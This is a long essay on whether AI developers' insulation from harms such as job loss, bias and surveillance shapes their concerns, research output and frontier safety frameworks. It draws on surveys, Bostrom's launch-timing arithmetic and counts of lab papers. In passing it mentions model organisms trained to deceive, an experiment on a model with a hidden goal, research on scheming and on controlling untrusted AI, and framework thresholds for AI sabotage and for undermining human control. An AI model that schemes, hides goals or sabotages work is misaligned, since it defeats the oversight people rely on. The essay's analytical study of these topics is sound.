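Employers watch developers too, partly because a copied file could be worth billions of dollars. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners on some rooms, restricted who could discuss certain projects and tightened its vetting of staff. Google had detected Margaret Mitchell's searches of her own email before it fired her. Developers could learn from this monitoring what it is like to be watched at work. But most of them can find another well-paid job, and being watched for leaks is different from being watched for signs of dissent.

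### Extinction

Wealth offers no protection from human extinction, because shelters help only in catastrophes that leave survivors. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a large piece of land in California he could fly to. Asked about bunkers in 2023, he said "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". Musk once told Demis Hassabis that people could escape to Mars, and Hassabis replied that the AI would follow them.

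Age makes more of a difference. Extinction would take about 50 years of life from an American aged 30, but about nine from one aged 80. Most developers are closer to 30, so they would lose more years than the average voter.

Developers may also have more to gain. If AI goes well, their shares could make them even richer, and AI experts expect more personal benefit than the public does. The largest possible gain is a longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, many from illness and old age, which a superintelligence might cure.

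His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average. With a superintelligence that works as intended, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today and could expect to live for another 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everyone immediately. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Rough US life expectancies give different limits for young and old people:

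| | Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if success means 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 50 | 96% | 29% |
| Bostrom's average person | 40 | 97% | 33% |
| Aged 80 | 9 | 99% | 69% |

These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching, but waiting for safer methods may be better than either. Bostrom's fuller models account for safety improving over time, people valuing the near future more than the distant future, and an extra year mattering less in a very long life. Under many assumptions, the best choice in these models is to develop the capability quickly, then pause for a few months or years before using it fully.

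Young people risk much less by waiting. In the simple model, the average person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. If launching now carried a 20% risk of extinction, waiting a year would be worthwhile only if it reduced that risk by about two percentage points. An American aged 30 has roughly a 1 in 700 chance of dying in a year, so a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough. Bostrom also argues that old, sick or poor people have a selfish reason to prefer an early launch, while comfortable and secure people should prefer a later one. Altman is 41, Dario Amodei is 43 and Hassabis is 50, and all three are rich. By this reasoning they should be more patient than most people. Bostrom mentions profit, glory and influence as private reasons someone might hurry anyway.

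The argument complicates the exposure view, which usually treats extinction only as something developers fear. If success means 1,400 more years of life, each percentage point cut from extinction risk adds 14 years to a selfish developer's life expectancy. She would therefore want her lab both to work hard on preventing extinction and to keep building AI, as the labs do. A developer who didn't expect AI to extend her life would have less reason to accept the danger.

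There are good reasons not to apply Bostrom's numbers directly. He counts only people who are alive now, leaving out the future generations that matter so much to effective altruists. An earlier analysis, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. When Bostrom introduced an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that it leaves out other important factors. His calculation also assumes that the benefits reach everyone, but an Anthropic founder could pay for a new anti-aging treatment long before a claims clerk could.

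People don't always follow their narrow interests. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so Bostrom's argument should appeal to him more than to most lab engineers, but he worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

### Contractors and data workers

Contractors and data workers have few of the developers' protections. In 2023 *Time* reported that a contractor for OpenAI paid workers in Kenya between $1.32 and $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of sexual abuse, torture and suicide, so that OpenAI could train software to detect such material. Some workers said the job had traumatized them. The engineers who used the labels did not have to read thousands of those passages themselves.

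Data workers' jobs are also easier to automate or move than lab engineers' jobs. *Wired* reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, had laid off more than 200 people who rated and improved Google's AI answers. Some suspected that their ratings were training a system to replace them. In 2024 the labeling platform Remotasks abruptly shut down in Kenya, and workers there lost access to their accounts. Lab engineers who lose their jobs usually get severance pay, and may keep shares worth more than data workers would earn in a lifetime.

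Data workers now include doctors, lawyers and physicists, whom some labs hire to write difficult test questions, often for more than $100 an hour. But even these specialists rarely receive shares in the lab, and labeling platforms often time each task or record workers' screens. Data workers would probably also benefit less than developers if AI succeeded.

The exposure levels in the table are rough judgments of each group's chance of harm and likely loss. High confidence means the evidence is direct or the conclusion follows from the definition, while low confidence means the level is inferred from a few cases or from people's pay and legal status.

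| Group | Job loss | Discrimination by AI systems | Surveillance | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders and early employees | Very low; high confidence | Low for most, higher for women and some ethnic minorities; low confidence | Low, apart from monitoring at work; medium confidence | Same as others of their age; high confidence |
| Recent lab hires who are citizens | Low to moderate; medium confidence | Low to moderate; low confidence | Moderate, mostly from their employer; low confidence | Same as others of their age; high confidence |
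| Lab staff on work visas | Moderate, because they may have to leave the country; medium confidence | Moderate; low confidence | High; medium confidence | Same as others of their age; high confidence |
| Programmers elsewhere | Moderate, and higher for new graduates; medium confidence | Varies widely; low confidence | Varies with citizenship and employer; low confidence | Same as others of their age; high confidence |
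| Data workers in poorer countries | High; medium confidence | Moderate to high; low confidence | High at work; medium confidence | Same as others of their age; high confidence |

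## Whether exposure changes what people worry about and study

If the exposure view is right, people with little to fear from AI's distributed harms should worry about them less than others do, but worry about extinction just as much. No large survey covers lab staff alone, but several compare AI experts with the public. Researchers in medicine, economics and political science have also studied how people's lives affect what they invent, study and support.

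### What AI experts worry about

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two Pew Research Center surveys. In August 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults and weighted their answers to represent the country. Between August and October, it surveyed 1,013 AI experts, all US residents who had written or presented work for one of 21 AI conferences. "Highly worried" in the table means extremely or very concerned.

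| | AI experts | US public | Does it fit the exposure view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly worried about job loss | 25% | 56% | Yes |
| Highly worried about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | No |
| Highly worried about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | Yes, because it can mislead anyone |
| Highly worried about less human connection | 37% | 57% | Unclear |
| Think AI is likely to do major harm to humans | 20% | 35% | No |

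Job loss is the risk that best fits the idea that personal exposure affects what people worry about. Pew Research Center found that 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But experts may worry less about job loss because they expect less of it, rather than because they are less exposed to it. Pew found that only 39% of experts thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public.

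These forecasts probably don't explain the whole gap. About 64 experts were highly worried about job loss for every 100 who expected fewer jobs, compared with about 88 per 100 among the public. The comparison is rough because it combines answers to two separate questions. Experts were also more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% to 33%). They can evidently expect job losses without being very worried about them. One expert told Pew's interviewers that they were excited about automating code "even though a lot of my job is software engineering".

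The result on bias is harder to explain by exposure. Most of these experts were men, and so few were Black or Hispanic that Pew could not report their answers separately, yet as a group they worried about biased decisions as often as the public did. They may know more about the subject from reading error rates like those Buolamwini and Gebru published. Pew's choice of conferences may also have raised the figure, since some dealt with ethics and identity, and speakers at such events probably care more about bias than the average engineer does.

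Experts were also less likely than the public to expect major harm to humans, even though their wealth and status would not protect them from the worst harms. But "major harm" is vague, and some people may have pictured something much milder than extinction.

Comparing men and women within the same profession is a sharper test of the exposure view. Women experts worried far more than men about data misuse, bias and inaccurate information, but about equally about job loss. This roughly fits the exposure view, since salaries protect women and men about equally from a layoff but don't stop software from making more mistakes about women. General pessimism can't fully explain the pattern, because women experts were more pessimistic about AI overall but no more worried about jobs.

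Two of Pew's other results fit less well with the idea that exposure changes what people worry about. Women experts were about as worried about impersonation as men experts were, although most of the people in fake sexual images are women. And among the public, men and women differed little on most concerns, even though women outside the AI industry face the same biased software. Working in AI may widen the gap. Only 27% of women experts thought that the people who design AI take women's views into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of men experts, and some of those women have presumably seen colleagues ignore women's views.

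Experts also differed by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Professors and company researchers are about equally safe from wrongful arrest, so loyalty to an employer, or knowledge of how it works, explains this gap better than personal exposure. In the AI Impacts survey, the two groups gave the same median estimate of extinction risk.

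Pew's experts probably included few people from AI labs. Pew grouped all private companies together, and the conferences it drew them from attracted people from business, policy and social science as well as AI research.

### Earlier and later surveys

AI researchers were already taking some harms to other people seriously in 2019. That autumn, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Each researcher rated five issues, drawn at random from 13, on how important it was for companies and governments to manage them carefully over the next decade. The five issues rated highest overall were bias in criminal justice, the safety of driverless cars, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance.

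Few of these researchers can have feared that an algorithm would keep them in prison. They had more reason to fear biased hiring software, but they rated hiring bias about 0.3 points lower than most other issues on a scale from 0 to 3. Publicity probably explains this better than exposure. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that software used in US courts more often mislabeled Black defendants than white defendants as likely to reoffend, and the subject became a popular research problem.

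Researchers also rated unemployment lower than the US public had in 2018, as the exposure view predicts. But they also gave a lower rating to value alignment, which the survey defined as making AI systems safe, trustworthy and "aligned with human values". Of the 13 issues, this was among the closest to the fear of losing control of AI, and sheltered people have no obvious reason to care about it less.

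Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, asked 98 AI researchers in 2019 which social issues were relevant to AI research and development. Discrimination came first, at 83%, followed by economic inequality at 82% and existential threats at 42%. Calling an issue relevant takes no commitment, so these answers don't show what the researchers would have worked on. Still, most AI researchers were and are well-paid men, and if a sheltered life were enough to make someone put existential threats first, the order should have been reversed. People at the labs must differ from other AI researchers in some other way, such as the ideas they already held when they joined.

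A newer survey, conducted in 2025, covers Europe better. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 practitioners, meaning academics and industry staff who work on AI. More of the public (83%) than of the practitioners (46%) thought AI's current effect on society was negative. But the two groups named similar areas of concern, and both worried most about the reliability of information. These practitioners were less worried about AI in general, whereas the exposure view predicts that they would be less worried about some harms than others.

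Practitioners' own interests showed more clearly in the survey's question about training data. Of the practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train models on publicly available material without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Loakman and Lin suggest a conflict of interest, since easy access to data could help practitioners finish research faster and earn more. Even so, 64% of practitioners opposed allowing training without consent. The question also concerns something practitioners could gain from, rather than a harm they escape, so the gap supports the commercial view at least as much as the exposure view.

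About 30% of the public respondents worked in technology but not in AI. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between them and the rest of the public, although their answers should have been closer to practitioners' if any comfortable technical job made people relaxed about AI. The group had only about 60 people, too few to reveal a small difference. Loakman and Lin also recruited partly through Reddit and university mailing lists, and they don't report results by sex or compare industry staff with academics.

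### How 272 experts ranked the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The experts were given 24 risks and rated how severe the harm was likely to be by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. They rated only the risks they knew well, but chose their top three concerns from all 24.

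| Rank | Severity, from 1 to 5 | Share of experts who named it a top-three concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous AI capabilities, 3.49 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 26.8% |
| 2 | Competition between developers or states, 3.49 | Concentration of power, 23.5% |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks, 3.49 | Disinformation and influence, 22.1% |
| 4 | Concentration of power, 3.47 | Loss of a shared sense of reality, 21.6% |
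| 5 | False information, 3.44 | Dangerous AI capabilities, 21.6% |

Both rankings mix catastrophic risks with harms that fall unevenly. Concentration of power would hurt most people but could benefit anyone who owns part of a lab. Even if governments and companies took sensible precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment at 11%, nearly as high as the 12% they gave for weapons and cyberattacks. But they counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and an economic harm can pass that threshold without killing anyone.

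The study can't show what staff at frontier AI companies think, because only nine of the 227 experts who named their type of employer worked at one, while 102 worked at universities. Men made up 68% of the panel, but the study doesn't compare ratings by gender or type of employer.

The experts in the study rated users and the affected public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They typically rated companies that develop general-purpose AI as moderately to highly vulnerable, mostly to lawsuits, damaged reputations and new regulation. They also gave those companies and governments the most responsibility for preventing harm. The study concludes that this mismatch between vulnerability and responsibility leads to "misaligned incentives".

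The experts therefore agree with the critics that developers are relatively sheltered. But the experts rated each company's people, operations and assets together, so their scores don't separate an engineer's personal exposure from her employer's legal bills. The study also didn't examine whether being sheltered changes what developers do.

### Inventors, scientists and their subjects

Data on inventors and scientists record what people actually worked on. Linda Griffith, a biological engineer at MIT, once grew a human ear on a mouse. She now studies endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue like the lining of the uterus grows elsewhere in the body. The condition has affected her own life.

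Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021) analyzed the text of all US biomedical patents filed from 1976 through 2010 and found that patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health. The difference persisted across decades and research areas. In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning explains that they used software from the National Library of Medicine to sort 441,504 patents by whether they concerned women's health, men's health or neither. He estimates that if men and women had invented equally often, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, an increase of 12%.

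Those figures imply that about one biomedical patent in eight focused on women. A 35% increase would bring that share to about one in six, so most patents by women were still about something else. The study is also observational. A woman may become an inventor because she wants to cure endometriosis, in which case her experience brought her into the field instead of changing the mind of someone already in it. The exposure view allows for both, but the difference matters to a lab because hiring more women would not necessarily attract the ones who care most about a neglected harm.

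People can also notice problems they don't have. Patricia Bath, the first Black woman to receive a US medical patent, invented a laser treatment for cataracts after observing that Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to go blind.

Scientists choose which projects to propose for grants, but funders decide which ones go ahead. In *Topic Choice Contributes to the Lower Rate of NIH Awards to African-American/Black Scientists* (2019), Hoppe and colleagues examined applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health from 2011 to 2015, using software to group them by subject. Black scientists were more likely than white scientists to propose research on communities and populations, such as the causes of health disparities, and less likely to propose work on basic biological mechanisms, which was funded more often. About 11% of Black scientists' applications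 succeeded, compared with about 18% of white scientists'. Topic choice accounted for just over a fifth of that gap.

Scientists' training, mentors and universities also influence what they study, so personal experience of poor health care may not explain the difference in topics. In 2021 Lauer and colleagues, also at the NIH, reported that applications on the less successful topics often went to institutes that funded a smaller share of applications overall, and that this explained the topics' low success better than reviewers' preferences did. Whatever the reason, many scientists who wanted to study these topics could not get funding. Similarly, an AI lab could employ people who care about surveillance and still do no work on it.

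### Founders and their customers

In *Social Push and the Direction of Innovation* (2023), the economists Einiö, Feng and Jaravel studied business founders, who have more control over their projects than grant applicants do. They matched startup founders to data on who used or bought their products. Women accounted for 54% of the time spent on phone apps from venture-backed startups. Their share was 9.2 percentage points higher for apps from all-female founding teams than for apps from all-male teams, and the gap was nearly as large among apps of the same type. Households headed by women accounted for about a quarter of sales of packaged goods such as food and cosmetics, and their share was 4.7 points higher when the founders were women.

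Family wealth mattered much less than sex in these data, which gives little support to the idea that developers' wealth shapes their priorities. Einiö and colleagues scored each industry by how strongly people's spending on it rises with their income, so finance scores high and food scores low. Patent inventors in Finland whose parents had about 2.7 times the income worked in industries that scored only 0.03 higher on average, when the average score was about 1.3. For Finnish entrepreneurs the difference was 0.14, but it fell to 0.01 without farming, where children often inherit their parents' farms. These scores may understate the effect of class because they compare whole industries and would miss a founder who aimed at poorer customers within one.

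Founders may also choose customers like themselves because they understand that market and expect to make money from it. *Social Exposure, Innovator-Consumer Homophily, and Inequality* (Einiö, Feng and Jaravel, 2025) used chance differences in who studied together at Finnish colleges to separate this financial motive from the effect of exposure. Entrepreneurs who had studied with more students from poorer families were more likely to start a business that sold necessities, and earned no less from it. Studying with more women led entrepreneurs to make more products for women. The effects were largest among men and people from rich families.

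This is the best causal evidence in the group, and it supports the version of the exposure view in which sheltered people neglect a harm because they don't notice it, over the version in which they neglect it out of self-interest. A rich man who studies with poorer students is still rich, so his own risks haven't changed, but he has met more people whose lives differ from his. The evidence also suggests that the right colleagues could partly make up for a developer's sheltered life, though college friendships may affect people more than a diverse office does.

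None of these studies compares a harm that falls on one group with a harm that threatens everyone. Like standpoint theory, they help explain why comfortable people would overlook wrongful arrests, but not why those people would focus on extinction.

### The white male effect

Research on how people perceive danger suggests that sheltered people may worry less about almost everything. In 1994 Flynn, Slovic and Mertz reported a survey in which about 1,500 Americans rated 25 hazards, including cigarettes, nuclear waste and climate change. White men consistently gave lower ratings than white women or people of other races, a pattern researchers call the white male effect.

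About 30% of the white men accounted for most of the gap in risk ratings between white men and everyone else, because they rated risks as extremely low. They tended to be more educated, wealthier and more conservative than other people, and to trust experts and authorities more. Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men may see less danger in the world because they create, manage and benefit from so much of it. That explanation resembles the view that personal exposure to harm shapes which risks people worry about, and it would apply well to AI developers.

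Kahan and colleagues (2007) offered a different explanation. They surveyed about 1,800 Americans and found that the effect came mainly from white men who favored social hierarchy and individual freedom. They argued that these men dismissed dangers such as pollution because taking them seriously would mean criticizing businesses and roles the men valued. If so, white men with other politics would not show the effect, however rich they were. In Sweden, where men and women are more equal, Olofsson and Rashid (2011) found no significant difference between the sexes, but people with foreign backgrounds still saw more risk than native Swedes. This fits an explanation based on social position better than one based on sex.

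AI researchers show a similar pattern. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, men tended to rate AI's problems, of every kind, as less important than other respondents did. This is a problem for the exposure view, which holds only if sheltered people worry little about distributed harms but still fear extinction. The white male effect fits Jeff Bezos, who called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, better than it fits Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could cause human extinction.

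### How far self-interest predicts opinion

Political scientists have long argued about whether people's opinions follow their interests. In a 1991 review, David Sears and Carolyn Funk concluded that self-interest usually has little effect on what Americans think about politics. In the 1970s, for example, some cities bused children to schools in other neighborhoods to end racial segregation. White parents whose children might be bused opposed the policy about as much as other white adults did, and racial attitudes predicted people's views much better. Sears and Funk found exceptions when the stakes were large and clear. California homeowners, for instance, strongly supported a 1978 measure that cut their property taxes.

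Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban dispute this conclusion in their book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014) and in a 2017 paper. They argue that earlier researchers defined self-interest too narrowly, as immediate material gain, when people also care about their families, their status and the groups they belong to. They also object that the statistical analyses often compared people who shared a party or ideology, even though people may choose a party because it serves their interests.

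Comparing only people with the same ideology can hide self-interest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 70% of renters and 30% of homeowners are left-wing, and that 80% of left-wing people and 20% of everyone else support rent control. Rent control then has the support of 62% of renters and 38% of owners, a gap of 24 points. But support is the same among renters and owners who share an ideology, so a researcher who compares only those people will find that renting makes no difference. That conclusion would be wrong if renting had made people left-wing, but right if they were left-wing already and their politics had led them to rent.

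A survey of lab staff would face the same problem. Suppose developers sheltered from harm neglected surveillance because they feared extinction more. A researcher who compared developers with equal fear of extinction would find that shelter had no effect, even if shelter had helped to produce the fear. Without that comparison, the researcher might attribute the neglect to shelter when the fear behind it came from something else, such as reading Nick Bostrom.

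Both sides of the dispute accept that self-interest matters when people have a lot at stake and know it. For a developer, the clearest such stake is probably stock. An Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares can calculate how much she would lose if the price fell, while her chance of being wrongfully arrested is small and hard to estimate. This supports the commercial view more than the exposure view. Yet many lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, even though slowing AI down could reduce the value of their shares.

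### What carries over to AI labs

An inventor with her own company can decide to work on endometriosis, but a researcher at an AI lab usually needs a manager's approval, computing power and a team to pursue a project. The people who control those things are also the richest at the lab and the most sheltered from harm.

Replacing a lab's staff with people who have more personal exposure to harm may have little effect on its research when leaders set the agenda. Suppose a lab spends 10% of its research time on distributed harms, and more exposed staff would raise that share by 35%, the effect that Koning and colleagues found for women's health. If staff choose how to spend all their time, replacing every sheltered researcher raises the share to 13.5%. If they choose how to spend only a fifth of it and leaders decide the rest, the share rises to just 10.7%. This example is only illustrative,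 because the 35% comes from another field and the other numbers are invented.

The same difference between leaders and staff may also appear in data on packaged goods. At manufacturers with patents, Einiö and colleagues found that going from all-male to all-female inventors was associated with a 2.7-percentage-point increase in the share of sales to households headed by women. The same change among startup founders was associated with a 4.7-point increase. They suggest that founders set a company's vision and inventors carry it out. The two figures come from different sets of companies and are too imprecise to rule out an equal effect. Investors' gender may matter too. In the data on phone apps, women's share of use was 16 points higher when all of a startup's venture capitalists were women than when all were men, though this estimate is also imprecise.

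Staff can still influence an agenda by refusing to work on something. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 58% of researchers strongly opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organization took it up. People don't always do what they say in surveys, but in 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees, few of whom were likely to have feared a drone strike themselves, signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

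## What labs research and what their safety rules cover

Most of the safety papers that AI labs publish are about how to make models follow instructions, how models work inside and how to test them. Few are about the people models could harm, which critics take as a sign that developers lead sheltered lives. But labs have also published little about AI systems seizing power, which developers have as much reason to fear as anyone.

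### What the labs publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reviews 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It sorts the papers by research approach and assesses how each approach might help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

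| Approach | Papers | Likely benefit to products |
|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Large, because it makes models more helpful |
| Interpretability, or how models work inside | 19 | Indirect, because understanding models may help to improve them |
| Robustness to strange or hostile inputs | 10 | Customers can use models for riskier work |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities or goals | 9 | Some, and regulators increasingly want them |
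| Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly negative, because restraints could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Large, because customers want true answers |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Little for now |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little |

The labs published three papers on power-seeking, fewer than one would expect if developers' fear for their own lives guided their research. They published ten times as many on human feedback, the technique that helped make ChatGPT a good product. This fits the view that commercial interests guide research, although the labs also published only three papers on honesty, which would help sales too.

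Research on model organisms is a better test of whether beliefs matter. These are models that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so they can study the problem, much as biologists study mice. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little incentive to do this work, partly because a company that knew how its products could fail might be easier to sue. But in March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and challenged four teams to discover it, which three did. The experiment seems unlikely to have been very profitable, and Anthropic's founders had worried about deceptive AI for years.

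Delaney and colleagues counted only work on large-scale risks, so their 80 papers can't show whether labs neglect bias. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) used a wider definition that includes bias, privacy and the effects of products already on sale. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies (the three labs, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities published from January 2020 to March 2025. Using keyword searches and a language model, they identified 1,178 of these as papers on safety or reliability.

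Strauss and colleagues concluded that companies were concentrating on alignment and testing, and that only academics still paid attention to bias. The claim about bias is too strong, since Anthropic published a study of discrimination in 2023 and OpenAI published one in 2024. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the technical documents that labs release with new models, where they report many of their bias tests.

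Their searches for particular risks are more revealing. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI got credit for half a paper if two of the four authors worked there. Misinformation and similar abuses came up in 53 of the universities' 3,578 papers (1.5%) and 8 of the companies' 1,527 (0.5%). Hallucinations and other errors of fact or code came up in a larger share of the companies' papers, 24 (1.6%) compared with the universities' 28 (0.8%). A chatbot that invents court cases is hard to sell to a law firm, but a lab may not lose any customers when a stranger uses its model to spread disinformation. The numbers are small, though, and keyword searches miss papers that use other words.

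Professors at Stanford and MIT are about as sheltered from AI's harms as lab researchers are, so personal exposure doesn't easily explain why the professors publish more about bias. Strauss and colleagues attribute the difference to both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger, but their figures can't separate these causes. Researchers who care most about bias may also avoid working at AI companies or lose their jobs there, as Gebru did.

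### When a harm counts as a safety problem

Among the conference papers that Silva and Oduro classified, the share about safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking the share about ethics, which stayed between 5% and 7%. Only 11% of the safety papers' abstracts mentioned a harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers' abstracts.

Silva and Oduro's definitions explain part of that gap. They classified most work on social bias as ethics and didn't count catastrophic risk alone as a social harm, so a study of how to stop someone from using AI to start a pandemic could be classified as mentioning no harm to people.

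A rough calculation suggests that counting papers on bias as ethics rather than safety could explain some, but not most, of the gap between the two classes. The ethics class includes 690 papers on stereotypes and social bias. If all 690 mentioned social harm and were counted as safety instead, the share of safety papers that mention social harm would rise from 11% to 33%, while the share of ethics papers would fall from 78% to 73%. The gap would shrink from 66 percentage points to about 41.

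Silva and Oduro also recorded each paper's vocabulary separately from its class. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language treat speakers of African American English unfairly. Developers use these filters to make models safer, but the researchers described the unfairness as an ethics problem.

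The definition of safety varies even more. Roytburg and Miller had classed 1,882 of the same papers as safety, but Silva and Oduro's models classed only 27% of those as safety and put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning. Estimates of how fast safety research is growing therefore depend on the definition used.

Catastrophic dangers were rare in the safety papers too. Of 2,182 papers, 28 were mainly about scheming by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrusted AI, while 761 were about interpretability. Among the 4,226 ethics papers, 1,778 dealt with fairness and discrimination, but only 27 with surveillance and policing and 58 with labor and data work. If researchers neglect distributed harms because they are personally sheltered from them, that shelter would also have to explain why they study discrimination so much more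 than surveillance or labor.

One likely reason is that some harms are much easier to measure on a computer than others. Among the safety papers, 94% relied on automated measurements and about 1% on data from human participants. In an afternoon, a graduate student can check whether ten models give biased answers, but finding out what happened to a few dozen laid-off claims clerks takes months of interviews.

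The count includes only one paper on biological risk, but it covers a whole field's conference papers and leaves out the system cards and company reports where labs publish many of their tests for biological weapons. It therefore doesn't show how much labs study biological risk.

### Who writes with whom

Safety researchers may hear little about discrimination because they seldom work with people who study it. Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between safety and ethics researchers by counting steps from co-author to co-author. They could connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one researcher from each group within five steps. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels, the figure rose to 21.5%, so the groups are modestly farther apart than they would be by chance.

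They also warn that the links between the groups depend on very few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors account for 88% of the shortest paths. But the figure was still 86% when the group labels were shuffled. Nearly all of this concentration comes from a few people writing many papers with many others, which has little to do with safety and ethics.

This separation could keep a lab's priorities in place even if no one there acts out of self-interest. The Finnish entrepreneurs who had studied with poorer students later made more necessities, and a safety researcher who never works with an ethics researcher may miss a similar influence. But specialists in most fields mainly coauthor papers with one another. The network also can't show whether people chose their colleagues because of their interests or developed those interests through their colleagues.

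### Harms that can stop a release

A lab's frontier safety framework comes closer than its papers to showing which harms it would delay a product to prevent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, and none concerns discrimination, surveillance or unemployment:

- A model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make chemical or biological weapons.
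- A model could help a well-funded team invent new weapons that might do as much damage as COVID-19, or more.
- A model that people rely on for sensitive work could sabotage it and so make a later global catastrophe more likely.
- A model could automate research so fully that it upset the global balance of power.

For now, Anthropic tests for automated research only in AI. Its models would cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's own research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic set this rule because it fears that automated research could speed up AI so much that all the other dangers would arrive very quickly, not because it wants to protect its developers' wages. Replacing workers in other jobs, such as every claims clerk in the country, would not by itself cross any threshold.

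This version took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on December 2. The table compares it with four frameworks that other companies published in 2025.

| Company | Main dangers covered | Discrimination? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control | No |
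| OpenAI, April 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | No |
| NVIDIA, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, unlawful discrimination at scale | Yes |
| Cohere, February 2025 | Malicious use, harm in ordinary use | Yes |

OpenAI's framework, for example, defines the dangers it tracks in a way that probably excludes job loss. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. If a million workers each lost $60,000 a year for four years, their losses would total $240 billion. That might be severe enough, but the losses would be gradual and a government could compensate the workers, so they would probably not meet the second condition.

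The two companies whose frameworks cover discrimination are NVIDIA and Cohere. According to Silva and Oduro, NVIDIA requires an independent ethics committee to review a model with a high risk of unlawful discrimination at scale. Cohere counts discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary use. Nothing suggests that these companies' developers suffer more discrimination than OpenAI's. Cohere's customers and its chief executive's beliefs explain its choice better than personal exposure does. It sells mainly to businesses, including banks, which can face discrimination suits, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, objects to how much attention extinction gets.

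Nearly every danger covered by the three labs' thresholds could harm a developer, which fits the exposure view. The severity view predicts much the same list, because most of these dangers could kill thousands of people. A lab may also see less need for its own rule on discrimination when the law already forbids it. Anthropic addresses other harms through its societal impacts research and its Usage Policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude. A customer who uses Claude to discriminate could therefore lose access, but the framework gives Anthropic no reason to hold the model back.

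Crossing a threshold doesn't automatically stop a release either. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if careful companies paused alone, the most careless ones would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the honesty of the change but warns that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

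Anthropic nonetheless announced on November 30 that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) names cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control as dangers that depend on developers' choices. He also writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family. Personal experience evidently influenced his choice of work, though it drew him toward a benefit of AI rather than a risk.

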